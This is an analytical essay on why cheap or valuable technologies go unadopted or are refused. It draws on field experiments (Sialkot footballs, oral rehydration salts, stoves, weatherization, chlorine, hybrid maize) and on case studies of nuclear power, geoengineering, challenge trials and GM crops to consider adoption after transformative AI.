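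Price matters least when a product does something that no other product can. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil argue in *The future of AI is already written* (2025) that societies can easily hold back a technology if a substitute works about as well and costs about the same, but not if the technology has unique abilities. Their contrasting examples are nuclear power, which competes with coal and gas, and nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite international efforts to stop them.

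The argument about governments also applies to buyers. The alternative to anaesthesia was to stay awake during surgery. A dentist demonstrated ether in Boston in October 1846, and surgeons in London were using it by December. In the model's terms, Δv was so large that the price hardly mattered.

Barnett and colleagues work for a company that wants to automate all jobs, and they chose their examples to support the strong claim that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies whatever it decides. They accept that human cloning looks like a counterexample, but reply that it would take decades to give anyone an advantage. Their narrower point about substitutes is more convincing. But a product may not stay unique for long after transformative AI, because an AI that can invent one way to meet a new need can probably invent several.

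### Overtaken before it spreads

A technology can also lose to a product that didn't exist when its makers started work. Babbage describes this in *On the economy of machinery and manufactures* (1832), using the English trade in machine-made net, a fabric used for lace. During a speculative boom, improvements came so quickly that makers abandoned half-built machines because newer designs had made them useless. One machine that had cost £1,200 sold for £60 a few years later, still in good repair.

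Net-making machines did very well as a group, but particular designs disappeared before anyone used them. A forecaster could have been right that mills would make net by machine and still been wrong about which design they would use. The same applies to forecasts about technology after transformative AI. The more narrowly a forecaster defines a technology, the more likely it is that something else will meet the need first. If a factory takes two years to build and a better design appears every six months, four newer designs will exist by the time it opens.

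The new owner of the £60 machine had paid so little for it that he could compete for a while with people who owned better ones. Old equipment often stays in use this way, because its price can fall until the equipment is worth running again. Babbage expected this to be temporary, after which even a machine in good condition would become worthless.

### Waiting for something better

Anyone who had paid £1,200 for that machine would have wished they had waited. In 1976 the economist Nathan Rosenberg argued that expectations of future improvements are an important and neglected influence on when firms adopt new technology, in a paper later reprinted as *On technological expectations* (1983). A firm may be sensible to turn down a profitable machine if it expects a much better one soon, even though the decision can look irrational or backward. *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption*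 (Weiss, 1994) tested this idea on firms deciding whether to adopt an innovation and found support for it.

The best-known example is the Osborne Computer Corporation, which made an early portable computer. In 1983 it publicised its next models before it could supply them. In the usual account, dealers cancelled their orders for the existing machine, and the company went bankrupt that September. Some people who have studied the collapse put more of the blame on a cheaper and better rival, the Kaypro, so waiting for the new models may have been only part of the cause.

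Waiting to buy a machine pays as long as its price falls by more each year than the machine would save. Suppose a machine costs £1,200 and saves its owner £300 a year, and its price halves every year. A buyer who waits through the first year gives up £300 in savings but pays £600 less. In the second year the price would fall by only another £300, which just matches the saving, so the buyer has no reason to wait longer than about a year.

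Suppose AI speeds up progress so much that the price halves every month. Each month of waiting costs the buyer only £25 in lost savings, so the buyer waits through five halvings and pays £37.50. The buyer has rejected far more versions of the machine but has waited only five months. Rapid progress can therefore make a technology look unwanted for a while but still bring widespread use sooner.

This reasoning assumes that the price keeps falling while nobody buys, but batteries, for example, became cheaper partly because people were buying them. If everyone waits for a product like that, it may stop improving. A supplier can avoid this by renting machines out instead of selling them, so that it bears the loss when a better model appears.

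## Why people and firms leave cheap, proven technologies unused

Some technologies cost almost nothing, have no better version on the way, and still go unused. Economists often explain this by *hidden costs*: the time, trouble, discomfort or lost income that a product brings but its price leaves out. In the simplest version, someone adopts a technology when

b > p + h,

where b is the benefit as that person judges it, p is the price and h is the hidden cost, all in dollars. AI may push p close to zero, but if h is larger than b, people will turn the product down even as a gift.

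Researchers can test whether people or firms leave a technology unused by giving it to a random selection of them and counting how many use it. But researchers can't tell from a low count why so few used it. The technology may be harder or more expensive to use than it appears, or its benefit may be smaller than the researchers believed.

### A cutting tool that cost workers money

Factories in Sialkot, Pakistan, make about 30 million footballs a year. Workers cut the panels from sheets of artificial leather with a metal die. In *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2017) describe a die they invented that cuts pentagonal panels in the tightest arrangement mathematicians know. It raised the yield of a sheet from about 250 pentagons to at least 272. After allowing for slower cutting, the die lowered a typical firm's costs by about 0.8%, or roughly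 a tenth of its profits. The firm would recover the cost of switching in 43 days.

In May 2012 the researchers gave the die to 35 firms, with a 30-minute demonstration. They gave 18 other firms $300 in cash, the value of the die, and 79 firms nothing. They expected the 35 to adopt it quickly and planned to study how it spread to the rest. After 15 months, only five of the 35 had made more than 1,000 balls with it. One firm that had received nothing had also passed that mark. It was one of the largest in the city and had ordered 32 of the dies at its own expense, so the invention evidently worked.

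The obstacle was how firms paid their cutters. More than 90% of firms paid them by the piece. The new die slowed cutters down, at least while they were learning to use it, so they would earn less while the owner kept the savings on material. Of 18 firms that explained why they hadn't adopted the die, ten gave the cutters' unwillingness as the main reason. In one factory, a cutter privately told the researchers that he could get 10 to 12 extra pentagons from each sheet, then told the owner that he could get "only 2 to 4". The large firm that bought its own dies paid its workers a monthly salary and a bonus.

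Atkin and colleagues then ran a second experiment with the 31 firms still in business. At each firm in a random half, they offered one cutter $150 and one printer $120, about a month's earnings, for showing the owner that they could use the die well. The other firms got a reminder and the offer of another demonstration. In each group, 13 firms had not yet adopted the die. Within six months, five of the 13 in the first group had adopted it and none in the second had. If the payments had made no difference, all five adopters would have been in the first group by chance only about one time in 50.

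Even then, eight of the 13 firms did not adopt the die, and five of those had declined to take part. At one of them, the cutter said the money wasn't worth the tension that would follow, because the owner would never pay him for the extra panels. Owners could have solved this by raising the piece rate. One told the researchers that he paid his cutter an extra 100 rupees, about a dollar, for the day. The researchers suspect that most owners thought of doing something similar but didn't expect useful inventions often enough to justify changing a customary way of paying people.

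AI could remove part of this obstacle. A camera and software could count the pentagons from every sheet, so the owner would no longer have to rely on the cutter's word. In the researchers' mathematical model of the dispute, an owner who knew the truth would adopt the die. But real cutters could still work slowly or spoil sheets until they got a share of the savings. In Columbia Business School's *Soccernomics*, Amit Khandelwal, one of the researchers, says that workers and owners commonly have different interests, and that firms may need to share the gains from a new technology to learn the truth about it.

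AI could also let firms replace the cutters with machines, but that wouldn't necessarily remove the incentive to misreport. Someone has to judge whether the trial of the machine went well, and a foreman whose job depends on having cutters to supervise could, like the cutters, protect his income by reporting that it didn't.

### Providers who misjudge their patients

Health care providers can also keep a cheap technology from reaching people who would benefit from it. Oral rehydration salts, which parents dissolve in water, replace the fluid and salts that a child loses through diarrhoea. Diarrhoea kills nearly 500,000 children a year, and the salts could prevent almost all of these deaths, according to Wagner, Mohanan and colleagues (2024) in *What Drives Poor Quality of Care for Child Diarrhea?* Most providers in developing countries know that the salts work, yet nearly half of the world's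 cases are not treated with them.

The researchers tested three explanations on more than 2,000 providers in 253 Indian towns. They sent actors, unannounced, to describe a two-year-old with diarrhoea. Some asked for the salts, some asked for antibiotics, and some expressed no preference. Some of those with no preference said they would buy any medicine elsewhere, so the provider could not profit by recommending antibiotics, which earn nearly twice as much as the salts. In half the towns, the researchers also gave every provider a six-week supply of the salts, to test whether shortages were the problem.

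When actors expressed no preference, 28% of providers prescribed or supplied the salts, compared with 55% when actors asked for them. Giving providers extra supplies raised the share by seven percentage points on average. Removing the profit motive made no difference on average, although it raised the share by nine points at pharmacies. Wagner and colleagues combined these results with surveys and estimated that providers' mistaken beliefs about their patients explain 42% of the failure to prescribe the salts, while lack of stock explains 6% and profit 5%. Providers thought only 18% of their patients wanted the salts, but households preferred them more often than any other treatment.

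These three causes account for only about half of the problem, so something else, perhaps habit, must also matter. The providers already had the medical knowledge, so an AI system that only supplied more of it would change little. A parent's phone could help more by prompting the parent to ask for the salts. On these figures, that would roughly double the rate, but 45% of the parents who asked would still leave without them. An AI system that treated children directly could bypass the providers, but it might prescribe the same way if it had learned from their records.

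### Doing the paperwork for people

Households sometimes turn down a technology even when nobody is preventing them from adopting it. The US government's Weatherization Assistance Program insulates the homes of people on low incomes, seals draughts and replaces old furnaces. The work is worth about $5,000 per home and is free to the household, but applicants have to produce utility bills, proof of earnings and the deeds to the house. *Are the Non-Monetary Costs of Energy Efficiency Investments Large?* (Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram, 2015) reports what happened when applicants had help with this paperwork.

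The researchers selected more than 30,000 Michigan households that probably qualified and picked about a quarter of them at random for help. Staff, many of them trusted people from the same neighbourhoods, made almost 7,000 visits to explain the offer. They followed up with about 9,000 phone calls and 2,700 more visits to help people complete the forms and to deliver the paperwork. Among the households offered help, 15% applied and almost 6% had the work done. In the comparison group, 2% applied and less than 1% had it done. The campaign cost over $1,000 for each home it insulated.

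The Michigan staff were doing much of what people hope AI assistants will do. Software might handle the same forms for a few cents and offer help to every eligible household in the country. If it did as well as the staff, applications would rise more than sevenfold, but 85% of households would still not apply. Households would still have to decide, meet contractors and put up with builders in the house. An assistant that a family already used might be more persuasive than a stranger at the door, since about a third of the households never spoke to the staff. That advantage would depend on people believing that the assistant worked for them rather than for the insulation seller.

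Making adoption easier also changes who adopts. By the programme's projections, insulated homes in the group offered help would save about 13% less energy than insulated homes in the comparison group, presumably because people with the most to gain were more willing to struggle through the forms alone. If AI reduces the effort further, each new group of adopters may have less to gain than the last, and the increase in adoption will slow.

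A later paper on the same programme, *Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver?* (Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram, 2018), gives a simpler reason for the lack of interest. The researchers found that the work cut energy use by 10% to 20%, only about 30% of the savings that engineers had projected, and cost about twice the value of the energy it saved. They found no significant difference in indoor temperatures, so the shortfall probably wasn't caused by families keeping their homes warmer. A household that had paid for the work itself would have earned a return of about minus 2.3% a year. Better-off people who don't insulate their homes may therefore be making a sensible choice, even if insulation has no hidden costs.

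Low returns can't fully explain why people refused free insulation. Fowlie and colleagues estimate that the energy saved was worth between $1,500 and $3,600 over the life of the improvements. A family that turned this down must have expected a great deal of trouble, doubted the savings, or never given the offer much thought. The experiment can't separate these reasons, and AI would address each very differently. It could do more of the work for a family that expected trouble, and show a family that doubted the savings what happened to the bills of similar homes nearby. A family that hadn't thought much about the offer would have to start paying attention to it before AI could help.

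Rising incomes could make people less willing to spend time switching to a new technology. Suppose that switching to some product takes 20 hours and saves $1,000. Someone who values an hour at $20 comes out $600 ahead, while someone who values it at $100 ends up $1,000 worse off. If AI takes over 15 of the 20 hours, the second person comes out $500 ahead, but someone who values an hour at $300 still ends up $500 worse off. After transformative AI, people might earn more and value their time more highly, or they might have no jobs and plenty of time for tasks such as dealing with builders.

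### Stoves that need looking after

Insulation takes little effort once the builders leave, but a stove needs cleaning and repair for as long as a family cooks on it. In *Up in Smoke*, Hanna, Duflo and Greenstone (2016) followed 2,575 households in 44 villages in the Indian state of Orissa (now Odisha), where nearly everyone cooked over smoky wood fires. The charity Gram Vikas offered them mud stoves with an enclosed fire and a chimney. In laboratory tests, the stoves burned less wood and let less smoke into the room. Each stove cost about $12.50, and the household paid 75 cents of that and provided mud and labour. A public lottery decided who got a stove first.

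Over 70% of the first winners had built a stove within six months, but they didn't use it for most of their cooking. In the first year, lottery winners cooked about 3.5 more of their roughly 14 weekly meals on a clean stove in good condition than other households did. By the third year the difference had fallen to 1.8. Stoves cracked and chimneys clogged, and families kept using their old fires alongside the new stoves. Carbon monoxide in the cooks' breath, which indicates how much smoke they had inhaled, was 7.5% lower in the first year, but the researchers found no effect after that. They found no improvement in health or reduction in wood use in any year.

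About 86% of the first winners had received training from the charity or a local promoter it paid, so ignorance was not the main problem. Even after all this, 89% of owners said they would recommend the stove, and more than half of those cited its lower wood use. Some were probably being polite, but the result is a reason to be wary of forecasting adoption by asking people what they think of a product.

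A better-funded trial in Guatemala shows that upkeep matters. Fieldworkers inspected each stove every week and arranged repairs, and women's exposure to carbon monoxide fell by about 60%. Maintenance can't explain the whole drop, because the stoves were also better, at $100 to $150 each. An AI system could provide the same service by detecting blocked chimneys and sending robots to clean them, though a society that could afford this could presumably give the villagers electric cookers instead.

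Even in Guatemala, the women's lung function did not measurably improve. Hanna and colleagues therefore think it plausible that the Indian families acted rationally. The families had heard that the stoves would improve their health, saw little improvement, and stopped doing the extra work. The researchers also cite a trial of a different stove among 227 households in Senegal. Families who received one were using it for about 71% of their meals a year later. If cooks elsewhere changed their habits for a stove that suited them, habit alone can't explain the Indian result.

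AI may do more good by redesigning products than by persuading people to use them. Families had to re-treat older malaria bednets with insecticide regularly, but manufacturers now make nets that keep it for years. Similarly, a stove with no chimney to clean would not depend on its users' diligence. To design one, however, an AI system would need to know how people use stoves at home once outside visitors have left. Hanna and colleagues needed years to learn this, and they note that if they had stopped after the first year, they would have projected that the benefits would continue for several more.

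### When people take what is free

The strongest evidence that price matters, even when it is already low, comes from an experiment with bednets. In *Free Distribution or Cost-Sharing?* (2010), Jessica Cohen and Pascaline Dupas varied the price of nets at 20 prenatal clinics in western Kenya. When the price rose from zero to 60 cents, still a 90% subsidy, the share of women who took a net fell by 60 percentage points. Women who got free nets were no less likely to use them than women who paid, although some aid workers had feared that people would waste nets they hadn't paid for.

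In Michigan, most people ignored $5,000 of free building work, while in Kenya nearly everyone took a free net. The difference is probably mostly in h. The women were already at the clinic and only had to carry the net home and hang it up. Sixty cents was also a lot of money for many of them. If transformative AI makes poor people much richer, small charges will stop deterring them, and if it makes products cheap enough to give away, the charges will disappear. Adoption could then rise very quickly for products that require little effort from their users.

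Chlorinating drinking water takes a little more effort, because someone has to add the chlorine every time. *Water Treatment and Child Mortality* (Haushofer, Kremer and colleagues, 2021) attributes more than 80% of children's deaths from diarrhoea to unsafe water. Enough chlorine for a family of five costs about 30 cents a month in Kenya, but Innovations for Poverty Action's *Chlorine Dispensers for Safe Water* reports that few rural families buy it, and that any increase in use from marketing fades when the marketing stops.

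Kremer, Miguel and colleagues (2011), in *Social Engineering*, tested several ways to get more people to treat their water with chlorine in a part of Kenya where fewer than 10% of households did so. The trials ran from 2004 to 2008 and covered 1,977 households and 88 springs, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Source Dispensers and Home Delivery of Chlorine in Kenya*. Information and marketing did little, but more than half of households used chlorine when the researchers delivered it free to their homes. *Social Engineering* also found that convenience and social context mattered a great deal. For example, a dispenser at the spring lets people treat the water as they collect it, in front of their neighbours.

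So an AI adviser that explained the dangers of untreated water would probably repeat the least successful part of the experiment. Cheap manufacturing and automated delivery would help much more by lowering both the price and the effort, but many households did not use chlorine even when it was delivered free. In most cities, the waterworks adds the chlorine, so households don't have to think about it. AI would help most if it made such systems cheap enough for villages, because a few engineers could then adopt the technology for everyone.

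### Farmers who had good reasons

The classic argument for assuming that people who refuse a technology have good reason to comes from maize. American farmers began to buy hybrid seed in large amounts in the 1930s. It typically gave 15% to 20% more grain than older varieties, but farmers had to buy new seed every year. In *Hybrid Corn* (1957), the economist Zvi Griliches fitted S-shaped curves to the share of maize land planted with hybrids in different parts of the United States. Each curve had a starting date, a speed and a ceiling, the share at which adoption would level off.

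Griliches found that profit explained much of the variation in all three. Farmers switched faster, and more of them eventually switched, where hybrids added more to their income. Seed companies first developed varieties for the places where they expected to sell the most, so farmers in Alabama got suitable seed about a decade after those in Iowa. Until then, Alabama's farmers had no hybrids worth buying, so their late adoption doesn't show that they were conservative.

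This is consistent with the football study, because a farmer who planted hybrids made the decision, did the work and kept the extra income himself, while in Sialkot these roles were split among different people. Profit should predict adoption best where one person bears the costs, gets the benefits and can see the result. The invention Griliches studied also had large, visible gains and eventually spread almost everywhere it was suitable, so his results may not apply to a product that saves a factory 1%.

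Kenyan farmers had access to hybrid maize, but many did not plant it, even though it raised profits considerably on average. In *Selection and Comparative Advantage in Technology Adoption* (2011), the economist Tavneet Suri used records of the same farms over several years to estimate how much different groups of farmers would gain from hybrids. The farmers whose harvests would have increased most were not using them, but they also faced high costs in getting seed and fertiliser, because roads were poor and suppliers far away. Another group gained less and did use hybrids. A third group gained roughly nothing and switched between using them and not. Suri concluded that most farmers were choosing sensibly, and that their situations differed in ways the average did not show.

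These estimates depend on a statistical model, since nobody can observe the same field growing both kinds of maize in the same season. If they are right, a forecaster who assumes every farmer would get the average gain will expect far too many to adopt. Forecasters can easily make the same mistake with insulation or stoves, where engineers calculated the benefit for a typical home that used the product as intended.

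AI would affect Suri's three groups differently. For the remote farmers, self-driving lorries or better-organised supply chains could remove the obstacle, and adoption might rise sharply. The farmers who gain nothing from existing hybrids need a different seed, which AI might help to breed. Making the existing hybrids easier to obtain would not help them. An AI adviser that accurately predicted what hybrids would earn on each farm would persuade some farmers to start planting them and others to stop.

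## Bans, regulation and public opposition

Governments, ethics boards and protesters can keep a technology from people who want it, as when a government bans a new seed that farmers would profit from planting. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) is a series of case studies in which someone could apparently have gained a great deal from a technology but held back because of the harm it might do to others. Its main author, Jeffrey Heninger, studied nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine.

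### Three technologies held back

Local protesters stopped a nuclear plant at Bodega Bay, near San Francisco, in the early 1960s. The American movement against nuclear power grew from there, but it never won a national ban. Stricter safety rules did more to end construction, especially when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission changed them while companies were still building. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. American companies have finished only two reactors that they started after 1978.

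Heninger estimates the losses from this by supposing that reactors replaced coal for a fifth of American electricity. At South Korean construction costs, which are about a quarter of American ones, nuclear electricity might be $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than coal. That would save $16 billion a year, and cleaner air would prevent about 20,000 early deaths. Replacing gas instead would save almost no money and prevent about 2,000 deaths. Coal's share of American electricity fell from 45% in 2010 to 20% in 2022, so achieving the larger savings would now require replacing every remaining coal plant.

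Politicians in Germany and voters in Italy openly decided against nuclear power. Angela Merkel's government chose to close all of Germany's reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident. According to research that AI Impacts cites, closing half of them cost $3.4 billion a year in operating costs and climate damage and caused 1,100 early deaths a year from air pollution. The benefits, less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents, were worth about $0.2 billion a year. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after Chernobyl, and in 2011, 94% of voters rejected a plan to bring it back. France, by contrast, gets about 70% of its electricity from reactors.

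Since then, Germany has closed its last reactors, but Belgium repealed its phase-out law in 2025, and Italy's cabinet approved a draft law that year to allow nuclear power again. In the United States, President Trump ordered the nuclear regulator in May 2025 to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) criticise this loosening of the rules in *Fission for Algorithms* and link it to AI's demand for electricity. Obstacles remain even with friendlier regulators. The Capitol Forum's *Nuclear Won't Save the AI Buildout* notes that the country still has no permanent store for its most radioactive waste, and that a single accident could set the industry back.

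The best-known form of geoengineering would spread fine particles in the upper atmosphere to reflect some sunlight and cool the planet. Heninger puts the direct cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year and the benefit at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. No government has tried it. Most climate scientists oppose it, which makes research money hard to get, and environmental groups campaign against individual experiments. The AI Impacts case study counts two attempts at outdoor experiments between 2010 and 2023, neither of which went ahead. In 2021, Harvard researchers postponed a test flight over northern Sweden after the Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, objected. They later abandoned the project.

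The estimated benefit assumes that the particles would work roughly as hoped and have no serious side effects. Governments are unwilling to rely on that assumption without outdoor experiments, which opponents resist partly because nobody has shown that the technique is safe.

The taboo has weakened since 2023. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes a three-day summit in Reykjavik in October 2026 with more than 250 people from six continents. Only a few years earlier, hundreds of researchers had wanted to end public funding for the field. But the technique has also gained new opponents, including Americans who believe that aircraft already spray them with chemicals. Legislators in 29 states introduced 70 bills against geoengineering or weather modification in the latest session, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy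 Theories Should Not Dictate Research*. Only one passed, but Tennessee, Louisiana and Florida now have bans. The University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) reports that researchers there interpret international law as weighing against the technique.

In an ordinary vaccine trial, researchers give thousands of people either the vaccine or a placebo and wait for some of them to catch the disease. In a challenge trial, they deliberately infect volunteers instead. This requires far fewer people and takes about two months, so it shortens a wait that AI can't shorten by thinking faster. The AI Impacts case study estimates that challenge trials could have brought COVID vaccines forward by two months. On one calculation, this would have saved the United States $0.8 trillion to $1.8 trillion and about 100,000 lives. A second calculation, based on death rates before and after the vaccines,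 puts the number of lives saved at only 20,000.

Both calculations assume that everything was ready for a challenge trial by July 2020. But Heninger reports that preparation usually takes 12 to 18 months, and at best about eight. Eight months before July 2020, nobody had identified the virus. A team that started in January 2020, prepared in eight months and ran a two-month trial would have finished in November, the month when Pfizer published the results of its ordinary trial. A challenge trial could therefore have saved the two months only if people had prepared in advance or been willing to cut corners. Heninger also considers a riskier plan, in which volunteers would have met people who were already ill, and thinks it might have saved six months.

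Researchers need permission from an ethics committee (in the United States, an institutional review board) to run a challenge trial, in which they deliberately infect volunteers. This requirement has slowed the use of challenge trials but hasn't stopped it. British researchers infected their first COVID volunteers about a year into the pandemic, after regulators had approved several vaccines. Challenge trials are fairly common for other diseases. In 2016 American regulators approved a cholera vaccine based largely on one, and Asimov Press' *Deliberate Dysentery* calls them indispensable to the development of R21, a malaria vaccine that the World Health Organization now recommends.

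### Who would have gained

These estimates add up to trillions of dollars, but most of that money would not have gone to anyone who could have made the decision. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* calls this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. The temptation for those decision-makers might have been closer to $10 billion than $1 trillion.

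Geoengineering would benefit people all over the world, but Heninger estimates that a large country that paid for it would gain only about $10 billion a year more than it does from its existing climate policies. A coastal city could protect itself for the same money or less by building sea walls. Many of the gains from nuclear power would go to people who breathe cleaner air but don't pay the electricity company for it.

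The AI Impacts case study says that Pfizer or Moderna could probably have made billions of dollars more by selling a vaccine two months earlier. But AI Impacts' later summary says this is doubtful, because demand was not changing quickly and the companies might have sold about as many doses anyway.

The gains were also small relative to the size of the countries that gave them up. The $16 billion a year that the United States might have saved on electricity is about 0.06% of what its economy produces. A country can go without that saving for decades without most voters noticing, and few people trace a death from lung disease to a particular power station.

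### Why opposition lasts

People blame officials for approving something harmful but rarely notice when they delay something good. Suppose a treatment has a 99% chance of saving 1,000 lives and a 1% chance of killing 100 people. On average it saves 989 lives. An official who gets no credit for the lives saved and all the blame for the deaths will think mainly about the 1% and probably ask for another study. American review boards are in a similar position. They don't have to justify their decisions, researchers can't appeal them, and the prestige from a successful study goes to the researchers.

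This imbalance shrinks when people know that a delay is harming them. In 1988 AIDS activists surrounded the headquarters of the US Food and Drug Administration to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and by 1992 the agency had created a quicker route to approval. The people an earlier COVID vaccine would have saved could not organise like this, because nobody knew who they would be.

When only a few dozen scientists work on a subject, a handful of them can decide whether it is respectable. Before 2006, scientists published one or two papers a year on geoengineering. That year Paul Crutzen, who had won a Nobel Prize for his work on the ozone layer, broke the taboo on the subject with an essay, and by 2009 scientists were publishing more than 50 papers a year. An AI system that does research has no career to protect, so such taboos might weaken, but people would presumably still decide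 which outdoor experiments to allow.

Accidents and scandals also stay in public memory for decades. Opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima, and critics of challenge trials cite the Tuskegee study, in which American doctors left black men with syphilis untreated for 40 years. AI Impacts can't say how much such events change people's minds and how much they just give existing opponents a memorable example. The timing suggests that Fukushima did matter in Germany, where Merkel's government extended the lives of the country's reactors in 2010 and reversed the decision within months of the accident. The Japanese government has confirmed one death from radiation at Fukushima.

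Blocking a technology prevents its makers from gaining the kind of manufacturing experience that made batteries cheaper. Costs often fall by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. At 20% per doubling, five doublings reduce the cost to about a third of its starting level, while one doubling reduces it only to 80%. Nuclear construction costs fell in this way until about 1970, then rose in most countries. Opposition to nuclear power helped create today's prices. An opinion piece in Utility Dive argues that reactors now lose to cheaper rivals, which may well be true at those prices, and that the world adds as much renewable capacity every two days as it adds nuclear capacity in a year. AI might recover some of the lost learning through simulation, although builders would still have to do the physical construction.

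### Does competition overrule refusal?

Barnett and colleagues argue that societies can refuse nuclear power because coal and gas do the same job, and they don't accept such cases as evidence that humanity controls its technology. They think efforts to stop a technology will fail when it gives adopters a quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early 19th century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. The United States classified strong encryption as a munition in the 1990s, and its restrictions collapsed within five years. They add that human cloning, whose benefits are slow to arrive, has been feasible for only about one generation, too short a time to test the rule.

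Inventors often come up with the same thing at the same time. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. This pattern is good evidence that someone will invent a technology once its components exist, but it provides little evidence about whether people will use it. Similarly, an essay in Asterisk about a chart of more than 1,550 inventions and the links between them notes that the chart shows little about how inventions spread.

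In *Technocalvinism*, Drago argues that societies do leave useful inventions unused. People in ancient Mexico put wheels on toys but built no carts. The usual explanation is that they had no animals to pull carts. Drago replies that they could have pushed wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded goods onto the animals' backs instead of using carts. He also argues that governments steered energy away from fossil fuels by subsidising solar and wind power for years before those sources could compete.

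The energy example fits Barnett and colleagues' rule better than Drago acknowledges. Governments found it easier to turn against coal once subsidies had produced a good substitute. But the example also weakens the conclusion that people can't choose, because a society can pay for the substitute that makes a technology easier to reject. If AI makes substitutes easier to invent, societies may be able to reject more technologies than before.

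Drago's best objection is that nobody could prove the theory wrong. If a technology spreads, the theory's defenders can say its advantage was decisive, and if it doesn't, they can say the advantage was too small or that not enough time has passed. A forecaster can avoid this problem by estimating the advantage before finding out whether the technology spread.

Allan Dafoe, who leads work on frontier AI safety and governance at Google DeepMind, argues that a group can ignore a new technology only until a rival adopts it and grows stronger. The group then has to adopt it too or lose resources to the rival. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he cited an old saying that technology merely opens a door, and added that military and economic competition "forces us through". Dafoe says historians who study individual inventors and firms tend to see people making free choices, while those who study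 centuries see the groups that lost the competition disappear.

His main example is Japan, whose rulers restricted firearms for more than 200 years. Historians doubt the strongest version of this story, since many Japanese kept old-fashioned guns, but the country did fall far behind Europe in weapons. The sea protected it until 1853, when the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon. Japan then went through 15 years of upheaval and began to modernise rapidly. The Mexican wheel fits this account too, because no neighbour with carts threatened the people who did without them.

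*Technological Change and the International System* also provides statistical evidence, from two centuries of data, that competition between states affects how fast they adopt new technologies, because leaders fear attack or coercion by countries that have moved ahead. However, Dafoe accepts that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era. A rich country with strong allies can make many inefficient choices without being invaded.

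Competition can also revive a technology that people had found easy to refuse. The AI Now Institute's *Reject the Expansion of the Nuclear Industry* objects that the US government justifies looser nuclear rules by citing the need to stay ahead of its rivals in AI. Reactors alone give no country a quick advantage, but they become harder to refuse if officials believe that AI gives such an advantage and needs the electricity.

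### Four questions to ask in advance

The dispute suggests four questions about any new technology. How large is the advantage, and how quickly does it arrive? Who benefits? Are there close substitutes? Does a country suffer if it is the only one to refuse the technology?

The more a technology adds to growth, the harder it is for a country to keep refusing it, because growth compounds. If a technology adds 0.1 percentage points a year, a country that refuses it will be about 2% poorer after 20 years than rivals that adopt it, assuming they started level. If it adds one point a year, the gap is about 18%, and if it adds ten, about 85%. A government could easily defend a 2% gap and might defend an 18% gap if voters felt strongly, but an 85% gap would make the country weak enough for others to coerce.

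Genetically modified crops are a useful test of these questions because countries made different choices about them. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists them as a plausible case but does not investigate them. Farmers began to plant them widely in 1996, and they now account for more than 90% of American soybeans and maize. In a 2014 review of 147 studies, Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim found that the crops raised yields by 22% and farmers' profits by 68% on average. Yet farmers in the European Union grow only one modified maize, mostly in Spain, and more than half of the member countries have opted out of growing it.

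The gains from genetically modified crops went to farmers and seed companies, while shoppers saw food that looked and tasted the same. The first modified soybeans also reached Europe at a bad time, in 1996, months after the British government admitted that beef from cattle with "mad cow disease" had probably infected people, having insisted for years that beef was safe. Europe could refuse modified maize at little expense because ordinary maize was a close substitute, and a country that kept growing it fell only slightly behind. But European farmers still feed their animals on imported soy, most of it modified, because replacing so much of it would be difficult and expensive.

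Golden Rice would mainly help the people who eat it. Its inventors, Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer, announced in 2000 that they had modified rice to make beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. A long-standing World Health Organization estimate is that vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and that half of them die within a year of losing their sight. The Philippines approved the rice for farming in 2021, but a court revoked the permit in 2024 after Greenpeace and a local farmers' group petitioned against it.

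Opponents caused only some of the delay. The first version contained too little beta-carotene, and a later one grew poorly. Even so, the answers to the four questions suggest that Golden Rice would have been easy to block. The benefits would go to poor children, who have little political influence, and no company stood to make large profits. Vitamin capsules are a partial substitute, and a country that refuses the rice doesn't become weaker than its neighbours. A technology can therefore be very valuable and still be likely to be refused. Bans on cultivated meat are probably easy to maintain for similar reasons.

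A technology is also easy to refuse while nobody knows whether it works. Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the two largest US school districts announced bans on students' use of generative AI. New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's is a moratorium for all students. In November, Education Week reported on a Stanford review that found only 52 studies able to test cause and effect. In those studies, AI did not consistently help students learn. Any benefit from using AI in school would take years to show in adult earnings, and students can still use it at home.

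School bans on AI may not last. New York City's schools blocked ChatGPT in January 2023 and reversed the decision four months later. If pupils in other cities began to learn twice as fast with AI, parents would find out fairly quickly, and school boards would find a ban much harder to defend.

### Three technologies AI might deliver

The table applies the questions to AI systems that replace workers, solar geoengineering that AI has made cheaper and more predictable, and a hypothetical drug that slows ageing. It assumes governments still make such decisions after advanced AI arrives.

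| | AI workers | Solar geoengineering | A drug that slows ageing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage | Very large, within years | Large, within a few years | Large for users, slower for the economy |
| Who gains | Owners of firms, and states with bigger economies | Most people, unevenly | Users, and governments that pay for health care |
| Close substitute | People using AI tools, perhaps for a while | Slower ones, such as cutting emissions | None |
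| Harm to a country that refuses alone | Severe | None, if others go ahead | Moderate, as people buy it abroad |

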